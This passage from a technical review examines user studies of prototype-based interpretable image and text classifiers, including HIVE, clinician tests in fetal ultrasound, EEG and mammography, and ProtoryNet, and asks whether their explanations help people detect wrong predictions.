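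Lin and Wright's own remedy penalises prototypes during training for responding outside the bird's outline. Accuracy was highest, at 82.0%, when the penalty allowed a moderate amount of background, partly because useful features lie along the bird's edge. No one has to inspect the prototypes, but the penalty cannot detect a confounder on the bird itself, such as compression artefacts in its feathers.

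## Studies with lay participants

Participants in the bird experiment with coloured squares knew what kind of fault to look for, but people who use a classifier usually don't. They see a photograph, a prediction and an explanation, and have to decide whether to believe the prediction. Several research groups have studied ordinary people in roughly this position, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

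The researchers all say they study interpretability, but they measured different things. Some tested whether people could recognise what a prototype shows, or whether they agreed that two matching patches look alike. An auditor must do both to check a score sheet. Others tested whether people could catch wrong predictions, which is one of the main reasons to check a score sheet. A few asked which explanation people liked best. Their preference may affect whether anyone uses a system, but it is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

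### Is this prediction right?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the first user studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, comparing them with two methods that display heat maps instead of examples. GradCAM, a post hoc method, highlights the regions that contributed most to a prediction. BagNet, a classifier, adds up evidence from small regions of the image. The 19 studies had 50 participants each, 950 in total, who were paid $12 an hour. On average, participants had heard of machine learning but barely knew the basics.

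HIVE has two tasks:

- In the agreement task, a participant sees a photograph with the explanation for one prediction and rates how confident she is that the prediction is right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.
- In the distinction task, she sees explanations for four different predictions about the same photograph and picks the one she thinks is right. Guessing would give 25%.

Both tasks hide the names of the species, so participants have to rely on the explanations rather than on what they know about birds. There was no control group without explanations because its members would have had no basis for their answers.

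Pilot participants found the full explanations overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues simplified them. For ProtoPNet, they showed the matching patches but left out most of the technical detail. For ProtoTree's distinction task, they showed the path through the tree up to the last two decisions, which participants made themselves to arrive at one of four species.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species picked from four |
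|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

The figures are for bird photographs, and the last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

If an explanation helps people catch mistakes, they should believe far more of the right predictions than of the wrong ones. ProtoPNet had the largest gap, at almost 20 points, but its participants still believed more than half of the wrong predictions. That share varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 36 points.

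With ProtoTree the gap was only 3 points. Overall accuracy on the agreement task was 53.6%, which is not reliably above chance. Kim and colleagues also tried a version better suited to a tree, in which participants looked for the first step they disagreed with, but accuracy was 52.8%. Participants could follow a tree, since they correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree. The difficulty seems to have been judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph.

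ProtoPNet's result looks better on the distinction task, where participants scored 54.5%, more than twice the chance level, though they scored higher with GradCAM's heat maps. But success on this task does not mean that people can catch errors. When the model was wrong, participants using GradCAM picked the right species only 26.4% of the time, although they could identify the species the model had chosen in 53.6% of the same cases. Kim and colleagues did not run the distinction task on wrong predictions for the two prototype models.

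### Do the matches look alike?

Participants in HIVE also rated how similar the matching patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no relationship to the model's similarity scores (correlation 0.06).

The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. Its scores are not comparable across images, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation and found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. They treat a negative value as agreement, presumably because the closest match has rank 1. Both values therefore have the expected sign, but neither is statistically significant. The reported p-values correspond to only ten data points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

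Davoodi and colleagues object to several parts of HIVE's design. People understand the steps of a graded scale differently, so fine-grained ratings are unreliable. ProtoPNet's rectangles can include parts of the bird that had nothing to do with the match. HIVE also sorts the prototypes by class and hides their similarity scores, while the model uses the scores of all its prototypes together. The study covers only two part-prototype methods, on one dataset.

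Their own study tested six part-prototype methods on images of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives from ImageNet. The methods were ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and four variants of ProtoPNet: TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet, SPARROW and ProtoPool. Every model used a ResNet-18 backbone. The researchers outlined the area where the match was strongest instead of marking it with a rectangle, and asked participants to choose between two options instead of giving ratings.

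They ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk. The first tested whether a prototype marks a relevant part of the animal or car and nothing else. The second tested whether a prototype and the region it matched show the same thing. Each of these had one version in which participants had to choose the better of two options and another in which they could also answer "both" or "none". In the third experiment, participants guessed the model's answer. The table gives the results of the third experiment and of the versions of the first two that allowed "both" and "none".

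| Method | Prototype acceptable | Match looks alike | Model's answer guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

TesNet ranked first in every version of the first two experiments. ProtoTree ranked second for its prototypes, but its matches did much worse, ranking third when participants had to choose one of two and fifth, just behind Deformable ProtoPNet, when they could reject both. The differences in the middle of the second column are too small to say much about the order.

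The low figures throughout that column matter more than the ranking. Davoodi and colleagues used the prototypes that were most important for each classification, and even for TesNet, people accepted fewer than half of the matches. Their study had a better design than HIVE and covered more models, and it supports HIVE's finding about similarity. People can often tell what a prototype shows but not why the model matched it to the photograph.

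The researchers attribute this to training that rewards correct classification. A model classifies correctly as long as a patch is closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of the other classes, even if it is not very close to any of them. In an extreme case, a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each group of animals, classified about 88% of the images correctly, although its prototypes barely resembled the regions they matched.

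The high figures in the first column call for some caution. Only people who judged seven practice pairs exactly as the researchers expected could take part. This kept out careless answers, but also people who disagreed with the researchers about what makes a good patch. In addition, a patch counted as good if it lay on a relevant part, whatever the network responded to there. In the experiment with compressed photographs, a prototype of a beak would have counted as good even if the network had responded to the compression.

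### Naming the class

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) used ten everyday classes from ImageNet, such as snowmobiles, because photographs of birds are hard for people who do not know the species. They showed 15 people the prototypes for a class and asked them to name it. Participants were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% of the time with ProtoTree's. The first prototypes on a path through a ProtoTree often have little to do with the class at the end.

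The same participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes, and 20% of ProtoTree's, fully useful for identifying the class. This is consistent with the 98% because participants saw all the prototypes of a class together, and one good picture is enough to identify the class. Of the ten snowmobile prototypes in the paper, two show the whole vehicle and three show background. The first two are enough to guess the class, but the background prototypes can still add points to the score. An auditor has to judge each prototype separately, so the 27% is the more relevant figure, although it comes from only 15 people and ten classes.

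### Can people predict the model's answer?

In their third experiment, Davoodi and colleagues showed participants the ten prototypes most similar to a photograph and the regions they matched. Each prototype came with a number that stood for its class and a relative confidence, with the strongest match set to 100%. Participants guessed which number the model had chosen. For ProtoPNet, they were right 96% of the time.

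Participants could guess a model's answer without looking at the birds. If seven of the ten prototypes are labelled 12 and have high confidence, the answer is probably 12. The experiment therefore tests whether people can follow the last step of the calculation. They can when each prototype belongs to one class, but ProtoPool's prototypes count towards several classes, and participants guessed its answer correctly less than half the time.

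Davoodi's group also left out photographs for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the model's answer. Ten were enough in most cases with ProtoPNet, but with ProtoPool they reproduced only 12% of the answers, and even 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39%. The group checked only that the answer stayed the same when they removed the other prototypes. Soria and colleagues required a stronger guarantee, which took more than 200 prototypes on average for a ProtoPNet that classifies birds.

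Identifying the model's prediction is much harder without the class numbers and confidences. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ten random bird photographs. For each one, they showed participants the strongest matches for the two species the model ranked as most likely and asked which one it had predicted. With ProtoPNet's explanations, participants were right 51.5% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance.

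In HIVE, people using the same kind of model had picked the right species from four options 54.5% of the time. The tasks differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the poorer result is that the model's top two species are the hardest to tell apart. An auditor would also most want an explanation in these cases.

### Several pictures for one prototype

Ma, Rudin and colleagues suspected that a single picture is too ambiguous. A person who sees several patches that the model treats as equivalent can look for what they have in common.

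The ProtoConcepts method turns each prototype from a point in the latent space into a ball with a centre and a radius. Similarity is constant inside the ball. Outside it, similarity falls with distance from the centre, as in ProtoPNet. With a radius of 1, for example, every patch inside the ball has a similarity of 0.69, while a patch at a distance of 2 from the centre has 0.22. All the training patches inside the ball illustrate the prototype equally well, because swapping one for another would not change the score.

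Training needs two extra terms. One draws each photograph towards several prototypes of its species instead of only the closest, so that the balls fill up with patches. The other keeps the balls small, so that their patches have something in common. The results are sensitive to the starting radius. In a version based on ProtoPool, with 202 prototypes, a slightly smaller starting radius left only 61 balls containing patches, and removing the empty ones reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a well-chosen radius, accuracy was about the same as without the balls. On birds, the version based on ProtoPNet stayed within one percentage point of the original's accuracy with all three backbones tested.

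A single picture can mislead. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet displays a patch with a red throat, and a person would naturally conclude that the red throat was the reason for the classification. ProtoConcepts displays several patches, including some with grey throats, which suggest a broader pattern of a grey head and the transition to a white breast.

When choosing between two options, participants who saw explanations from ProtoConcepts guessed the model's answer correctly 62.1% of the time, significantly better than both chance and the 51.5% for ProtoPNet. Ma and colleagues collected 50 responses and discarded one from each of the two surveys because of nonsensical comments. They compared two separately trained networks, so some of the gain may come from better prototypes rather than the number of pictures.

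Showing more pictures is still an easy improvement, and it addresses a weakness of projection, since a single source photograph cannot show which of its properties count. It would not help with compression artefacts, though, because viewers shown several compressed images of beaks would still see only beaks.

### Liking an explanation

The participants in HIVE also said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it. On average they wanted 6.2 percentage points more for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. With a strong backbone, prototypes usually reduce accuracy by no more than about three points, so most of these people would presumably accept the loss. They valued the explanations highly even though they had often failed to recognize a wrong answer with the explanations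 in front of them. They rated their understanding of the method slightly lower after seeing their own results.

Preferences can also be hard to interpret. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to create prototypes for an already trained classifier, without access to any training data. In an unpaid online questionnaire, participants ranked three methods by how well they reflected the way the model had reached its decision. ProDG came first with an average rank of 1.85, ahead of InfoDisent with 1.95 and EPIC, which takes its prototypes from real images, with 2.20. But the participants saw only pictures and could not know how the model had reached its decision, so they could only judge which explanation seemed most plausible, and a misleading explanation can seem very plausible.

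The questionnaire also included a test with right and wrong answers. On ImageNet, participants chose between prototypes created from the classes the model responded to most strongly and prototypes created from random classes. They were right 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% and 59% listed for the other two methods, though these figures may not be comparable. For birds, Borycki and colleagues list 62% for ProtoConcepts with the same p-value that Ma's group reported, so the number seems to come from that earlier study, in which people did a different task.

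### Faithful explanations of wrong answers

The models in these studies can draw on evidence outside the regions their explanations highlight, so poor results might be due to unfaithful explanations. A 2026 pilot study by Tomczyk and colleagues offers a first test of this. Their model, IsoPartFormer, computes each part's contribution from that part alone. They compared it with GradCAM and two less faithful part-based models on both of HIVE's tasks. Each of the 33 participants saw three photographs per method in each task, giving 99 answers per method in each task.

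| Explanation | Right species picked from four | Model's choice picked from four | Wrong predictions rejected | Balanced accuracy in the agreement task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 40.8% | 53.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 24.0% | 50.8% |
| GradCAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 57.1% | 64.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right predictions that people accepted and the share of wrong predictions that they rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

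IsoPartFormer did best when participants had to pick the correct species or the species the model had chosen, though its lead over GradCAM and ProtoViT in picking the correct species could easily be due to chance. In the agreement task it did little better than guessing, and participants accepted about 59% of its wrong predictions. GradCAM, the only post hoc method of the four, did best in that task, but the sample is small and its 95% interval (56% to 73%) overlaps with IsoPartFormer's (44% to 63%). The models also made different mistakes, some of which may have been easier to spot. Still, there is no sign that faithfulness by itself helped people catch errors.

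IsoPartFormer's misclassification of a common tern as an elegant tern suggests why. More than half of the evidence came from the bird's body, and the explanation correctly reports this and shows the body next to those of elegant terns from the training photographs. The resemblance seems a good reason to believe the answer unless the viewer knows how the two species differ. Kim and colleagues regard testing with people who have this expertise, or with those who would use the system, as ideal.

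## The fetal ultrasound study and other tests with clinicians

In a study published in November 2025, Nicolson and colleagues tested a prototype model with nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics, seven of whom performed obstetric scans every day. The participants estimated gestational age, the time since the start of a pregnancy, from ultrasound images of the fetal head. They first worked alone, then with the model's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well. Unlike most tests of this kind, the study can therefore measure the effect of the explanations separately from that of the predictions.

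### From species to weeks

ProtoPNet picks one class from a list, but gestational age can take any value. Nicolson and colleagues therefore divided the range from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 intervals, most about two weeks long, and treated each as a class. The network outputs an interval, such as 18–20 weeks. Even if it picks the correct two-week interval, an estimate taken from the midpoint can be up to seven days off.

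The researchers made two other changes. They let a prototype count towards several age intervals instead of one, because fetuses of neighbouring ages look similar. The network also had 65 prototypes, too many to show to a clinician, so they removed all weights below 0.25 and trained the network a little further. The four prototypes that clinicians saw then accounted for an average of 80% of the model's reasoning, up from 42%, which still left a fifth of it unseen.

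Sonographers normally take measurements such as head circumference and look them up on a growth chart. In this study they had to judge the fetus's age by eye, which nobody trains them to do. Nicolson and colleagues consider them the best-qualified people for the task but not experts in it, because no such experts exist.

### Three stages

The clinicians looked at 65 images in each stage and waited at least 24 hours before starting the next. In the third stage they saw heat maps and matching regions from training images, with the explanation "this looks like that".

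| Measure (average) | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's interval | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

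The predictions reduced the error by 7.8 days (p = 0.008). The explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be chance (p = 0.6). Nicolson and colleagues used a test that treats the two stages as if different people had taken part, which can miss small but consistent changes. However, they also list each clinician's change, and a paired test on those ten numbers gives p ≈ 0.35. The 95% interval runs from about 4.5 days better to about 1.7 days worse, so the explanations may have been quite useful, useless or slightly harmful.

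The model on its own was off by 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average if they had copied it. This makes their error hard to interpret, because anything that persuaded them to follow the model more closely would probably have reduced it, even if they had learned nothing from the explanation.

### When is it right to follow the model?

For this reason, Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance, meaning how far the model's advice changes a person's estimate. Suppose a clinician first estimates 30 weeks, the model's estimate is 26 weeks, and she then settles on 27. The usual measure is

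weight of advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

which here is 3/4, or 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it completely.

The researchers judge a clinician's reliance on the model against the fetus's true age. They call it appropriate if she moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the true age than her first estimate, or if she doesn't move towards it when it isn't closer.

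| True age | Second estimate | Was the model closer than her first estimate? | Type of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 weeks | 27 weeks | Yes | Appropriate |
| 25 weeks | 30 weeks | Yes | Under-reliance |
| 31 weeks | 27 weeks | No | Over-reliance |
| 31 weeks | 30 weeks | No | Appropriate |

This definition doesn't require a cutoff for how many days off a correct estimate can be. But it depends only on the direction of the move, not its size. If the true age is 29 weeks, the model estimates 26, and a clinician changes her estimate from 30 to 29, she is exactly right. Yet this counts as over-reliance because her first estimate was closer than the model's. A person can also score well by always moving towards a model that is usually more accurate, without looking at its explanations.

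None of the three measures of reliance rose significantly when the clinicians saw explanations. In the third stage, under-reliance (ignoring good advice) was about twice as common as over-reliance. In HIVE, by contrast, the lay participants too often believed bad advice.

### Who did better and who did worse

Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six clinicians had a smaller error than with predictions alone, and four had a larger one. The change in error ranged from a decrease of 7.1 days to an increase of 4.6 days.

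Some of these changes seem to come from following the model more or less often. One clinician's estimates fell within the model's interval 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. This clinician said that seeing where the model looked had improved their trust in it. Another clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The explanations had made this clinician lose interest in the model's predictions, to the point of not revealing them. But a third clinician's error also fell by 7.1 days, although their agreement with the model rose only from 29% to 37%. This clinician had used the explanations as a guide to where to look, though the explanations were sometimes "completely off".

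Clinicians who said that the explanations were helpful tended to improve (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). A hospital could not use this to decide in advance who should see explanations, because the researchers asked about helpfulness only after the third stage. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their age, experience or opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. With ten people, though, only a very strong predictor would have stood out.

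Some of the complaints concern the design. One clinician could not understand why explanations came from pregnancies at completely different stages, which probably happened because a prototype could count towards several intervals. Another found that the boxes and heat maps often had nothing to do with the test image. A third wanted only proof that the algorithm was accurate, which is close to what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

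The clinicians' confidence rose slightly at each stage, but their trust did not. Their average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 after they saw explanations, though not significantly (p = 0.084). Their comfort with using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 after it (p = 0.046).

Participants who found the explanations helpful gave more high and more low confidence ratings in the third stage. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that they used the explanations to judge how certain to be. That would be a benefit only if they were also more accurate when they felt more confident, which a wider spread of ratings does not establish.

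All ten clinicians went through the stages in the same order. No group repeated the second stage without explanations, so practice or fatigue may have caused part of the change between the last two stages. None had used heat maps to analyse images before, and they spent only about 20 seconds on each image in the third stage. Longer use or better training might help. The result may also differ for specialists reading familiar kinds of images.

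Under the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to interpret the output correctly, with the help of the available interpretation tools. Nicolson and colleagues point out that this assumes explanations improve oversight, but some of their participants performed worse when given explanations.

### Brain recordings in intensive care

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) reported a much more favourable result in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, published in NEJM AI. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive care units use it to detect seizures and several similar patterns that can also harm the brain. The task was to sort recordings into six classes: seizures, four seizure-like patterns, and everything else.

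The model, ProtoPMed-EEG, compares whole 50-second recordings instead of parts. It has 45 prototypes, five for each class and one for each of the 15 pairs of classes. The prototypes for pairs represent recordings that lie between two patterns. Only recordings that at least 20 raters had labelled could become prototypes. This was a sensible precaution because two raters agreed on just 52% of recordings on average.

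The eight people who completed the user study included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, but no EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 recordings once alone and once with the model's help, two weeks apart. Average accuracy was 47% alone and 71% with help, and all eight improved.

Unlike the ultrasound study, this one varied the order at random. A preprint of the paper, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, lists the results for each person, which give these averages:

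| Order | People | Alone | With help | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone first | 5 | 45.6% | 72.6% | 27.0 |
| With help first | 3 | 49.3% | 69.3% | 20.0 |

If practice raised accuracy by the same amount in both groups, it added about 3.5 points and the model's help added about 23.5. The groups were tiny, but practice does not explain most of the improvement.

The study does not show whether the explanations helped, because it had no stage with predictions alone. The screen showed the recording next to a similar prototype, the prototype's class, and a bar chart of the model's probabilities for all six classes. In the ultrasound study, predictions accounted for 7.8 days of the 9.2-day drop in error, and most of the gain here may have come from them too. The comments in the preprint fit this reading, since one user found the probabilities useful and another thought the model struggled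 most with finding comparable recordings.

According to a Duke University release (Medical Xpress, 2024), the users also did better than people who had used a similar black-box algorithm in a previous study. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because the participants, the recordings and the accuracy of the algorithms may all have differed between the two studies.

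In the same release, Rudin, who co-wrote the paper, says the interpretable prototype model was more accurate than its black-box counterpart. Its average AUROC was 0.91, against 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the black box whose layers it started from. But SPaRCNet works on 10-second recordings and the prototype model combines five of them, so the longer input may explain some of the gain. The reported significance also depends on treating recordings from the same patient as independent. When Barnett and colleagues resampled whole patients instead, the prototype model had the higher AUROC in only 77% of samples.

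Barnett and colleagues describe the explanations as perfectly faithful, but they acknowledge that a clinician has to guess how features such as the height and spacing of the waves affect those similarities. The participants saw only one of the 45 prototypes at a time, while the full interface shows three with their scores. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, a related 2025 paper on detecting abnormal discharges between seizures, reports a user study in which the model's reasoning matched clinical intuition, but this doesn't show that the model improves clinicians' decisions.

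### What radiologists think of the prototypes

Specialists can also judge the prototypes directly, which is closer to what an auditor does. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) describes a 2022 study that trained ProtoPNet to tell benign from malignant breast masses on mammograms. A radiologist with 16 years of experience rated the prototypes, the matches and the complete explanations from one to five.

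Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues later asked two radiologists similar questions about breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles into a stack of slices (*An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, 2025). Berti had also worked on the earlier study.

| Rated acceptable | Mammography | Tomosynthesis, radiologist 1 | Tomosynthesis, radiologist 2 |
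|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prototypes | 50% | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Malignant prototypes | about 88% | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Matches | 20 of 30 | 14 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Complete explanations | 50% (benign), 89% (malignant) | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22 |

Carloni's explanation for the difference between benign and malignant masses on mammograms is plausible. An irregular outline is suspicious even if it appears in only one view, so a single patch can show it. One patch isn't enough to call a mass benign, because a radiologist has to check both views and rule out other possibilities. But the tomosynthesis ratings show the reverse pattern, with benign prototypes more acceptable than malignant ones. The mammography figures come from one person and at most 29 prototypes, and the tomosynthesis dataset had only 200 scans of 101 patients, including those set aside for testing. The pattern may therefore reflect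 the particular model more than the disease.

Prototypes did not reduce accuracy in either study. On mammograms, ProtoPNet classified 68.5% of the masses correctly, compared with 65.4% for its black-box baseline. On tomosynthesis, the prototype model had a balanced accuracy of 70% and the baseline 64%. Both kinds of model scored low, and Carloni notes that other researchers generally reached higher accuracy on the same mammograms with ordinary networks.

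The low accuracy also casts doubt on the most favourable rating. The radiologist found 89% of the explanations for malignant classifications convincing, but about a third of the masses that the model called malignant in the full test set were benign. Unless her sample contained unusually few errors, some of the explanations that convinced her must have supported wrong answers. She seems to have had the same difficulty as lay participants had with birds, despite her 16 years of experience.

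Specialists may also give a model too much credit when its explanation makes no sense to them. One of the radiologists in the tomosynthesis study found parts of the explanations inconsistent with the signs they are trained to look for, and suggested that the computer probably reads the image in a different grayscale. A clinician in the ultrasound study made a similar suggestion about an area of the skull too blurred to analyse with the naked eye: "maybe the algorithm can". They may be right, but a match that makes no medical sense can also be the first sign of a spurious prototype, like the ones for coloured patches next to skin lesions. An auditor should check for that before concluding that the model detects something specialists can't see.

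### How often researchers test explanations

*Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging, most of them published since 2024, and analyses a core of 101 in detail. Only 26 of the 101 explain their predictions by showing parts of images or past cases, and only four of the 26 test whether the explanations are faithful.

Many of the other 75 use prototypes for different purposes, such as learning from a few labelled images or adapting a model to another hospital's scanners. Some discard the prototypes after training, so a medical model "with prototypes" may have none for an auditor to inspect.

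The share of four in 26 may not hold for the whole field. For the two most common tasks, classification and outlining structures in images, the core includes only papers with a new prototype design. It leaves out hundreds that apply an existing design to new data, and some of those may test faithfulness. The survey also excludes one-dimensional signals such as EEG.

Le and colleagues recommend testing faithfulness by removing the matched region from the image, and testing clinical usefulness separately through studies with clinicians.

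## Text classifiers that compare sentences

In text, a prototype can be a sentence that anyone can read, such as "I won't be going back", whereas people have to guess what the picture of a visual prototype stands for. Since 2019 researchers have used sentence prototypes to classify reviews, tweets and news. Readers can still be misled if the network matched a prototype for a different reason than they assume, which can happen in many ways with text.

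### What counts as a part

ProtoPNet takes its parts from a grid over the image, and a beak is recognizable in any cell. Sentences have no such grid, and the meaning of each part depends on the rest. The word "good" helps praise a restaurant in "the food was good" but criticize it in "the food used to be good". "I can't recommend it" and "I can't recommend it enough" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while "the soup was cold" and "we waited an hour" have almost nothing in common except that both are complaints. One sentence can also make two points, as in the example "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude" from *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025).

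Ming and Qu (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, avoided the question by comparing whole texts. Their model, ProSeNet, uses an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM turns a review into one vector, and the similarity to each prototype is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the two. A weighted sum then gives the answer, much as in ProtoPNet. In one example, the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" gets

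0.69 × 2.1 (good food but worst service) + 0.30 × 1.1 (service is really slow) ≈ 1.8 points for negative.

ProSeNet correctly classified 95.5% of restaurant reviews of fewer than 25 words as positive or negative, compared with 95.6% for an LSTM of the same size without prototypes. Longer reviews are harder to explain by comparing them with prototypes, because a review that praises the food, complains about the waiter and mentions the bill rarely resembles any other review as a whole.

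### ProtoryNet: one prototype for each sentence

Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, therefore compared one sentence at a time. ProtoryNet is early work, but it shows clearly what the design can and can't explain. An encoder, which is a language model already trained on other text, turns each sentence into a vector. The network computes

similarity = exp(−d / 10)

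for every prototype and keeps only the highest value, so each sentence has exactly one match. An LSTM reads the matches in order and outputs a number between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive).

The table follows a three-sentence review, shortened from one of Hong's examples. The matches are real, but the distances are invented.

| Sentence | Closest prototype | Distance | Similarity | Prototype's sentiment score |
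|---|---|---|---|---|
| I used to love this place | I love this place | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.972 |
| But the service was terrible | Food was terrible | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.011 |
| I won't be coming back | I won't be going back | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.011 |

This model has 15 prototypes, so the LSTM receives three rows of 15 numbers, each with one nonzero value. It should classify the review as negative based on a positive match followed by two negative ones. It doesn't receive the words "used to", because the first match drops them.

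Other matches lose more of a sentence's meaning. ProtoryNet matched a customer's comment that a restaurant was "pricey but well worth it" to a complaint about spending "that kind of money" on poor service, with a score of 0.028. Both sentences are about price, but they express opposite opinions. ProtoryNet still classified the review as positive because its other sentences were full of praise.

Hong and colleagues display the sentiment scores as a line that rises and falls through the review. They obtain each score by running the prototype through the finished model on its own. The LSTM receives only the sequence of matches, not these scores, so the sequence is faithful but the line is an illustration added afterwards. An auditor can't recompute the answer from the matches or the line, though she can from a ProtoPNet score sheet.

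The researchers tried to replace the LSTM with something readable. On Yelp reviews, a decision tree that used the sentiment scores reached 92.3% and a simple average of the scores reached 80.2%, compared with 96.2% for the LSTM. They conclude that the position of a sentiment in a review matters. That is plausible, but the replacements also had less information, because they received only a score for each sentence and not the prototype it had matched.

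### Accuracy and the number of prototypes

ProtoryNet starts with 200 prototypes, most of which are unnecessary. On Amazon reviews, 92 were not the closest match for any sentence in the validation set, while the most frequently matched prototype accounted for more than 40% of all sentences. Hong and colleagues remove the rarely matched prototypes and retrain the LSTM. The last column below gives the smallest number of prototypes that kept the accuracy unchanged.

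| Reviews | DistilBERT | ProtoryNet | ProSeNet | Bag of words | Prototypes left in ProtoryNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (films) | 93.1% | 91.4% | 86.3% | 87.7% | 8 |
| Amazon | 94.0% | 91.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% | 14 |
| Yelp | 96.7% | 96.2% | 93.2% | 90.8% | 15 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 90.3% | 88.1% | 86.9% | 78.5% | 23 |
| Hotels | 97.6% | 96.1% | 93.0% | 90.5% | 7 |
| Steam (games) | 95.5% | 92.4% | 83.4% | 84.4% | 17 |

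The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, by continuing its training on the reviews. It beat ProtoryNet by 1.9 points on average, even though the comparison somewhat favors ProtoryNet, whose encoder has more than 256 million adjustable values, far more than DistilBERT. The bag-of-words model, which counts words but ignores their order, still beat ProSeNet on two of the six datasets. Much of the sentiment in a review evidently lies in its vocabulary, so these tests are a weak measure of how the models handle word order and negation.

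An auditor can read 15 prototypes in about a minute, but a list this short can't describe in any detail what people write about restaurants. The figures above are for a version that also fine-tunes the encoder. Hong and colleagues note that this training can move sentences towards the prototypes they match, so the encoder may do most of the classifying before the comparison, leaving the prototypes as little more than labels for "praise" and "complaint". When the researchers froze the encoder, accuracy fell on all six datasets, by 11 points on Rotten Tomatoes.

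### What people could do with the matches

Ming and Qu tested ProSeNet on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a review and three prototypes, the model's closest match and two random ones, and picked the prototype with the most similar sentiment or "none of the above". Excluding questions where "none of the above" was the most common answer, the majority picked the model's match 61.8% of the time. Individual participants agreed with the majority 66.7% of the time, so the task was not easy for people either.

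The researchers then replaced 13 prototypes that had caused disagreement and removed five. The model's accuracy hardly changed. In a second test, the majority picked the model's match 68.2% of the time. That is a gain of four or five questions out of 70, which is too small to be sure that the editing helped.

Hong and colleagues gave a similar task, again with four options, to 111 people, some with advanced knowledge of neural networks and some without. Both groups picked the model's match significantly more often with ProtoryNet than with ProSeNet, and expertise made no significant difference. Some of ProtoryNet's advantage must come from length, since two sentences are easier to compare than two reviews. Random alternatives also make the test easy, because many will express the opposite sentiment.

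In a second task, which was closer to auditing, participants saw three reviews that the model had misclassified and had to find the prototype responsible. One review was a complaint about a car repair that ended with "Unbelievable!" ProtoryNet had matched the first two sentences to complaints but the last one to "but eh", with a score of 0.683, and had classified the review as positive. ProSeNet's closest matches for the same text were reviews of a shop, a Starbucks and a plate of fried chicken, so it is hard to tell which one caused the error. Participants were more accurate with ProtoryNet, though the difference was not significant for the non-technical group.

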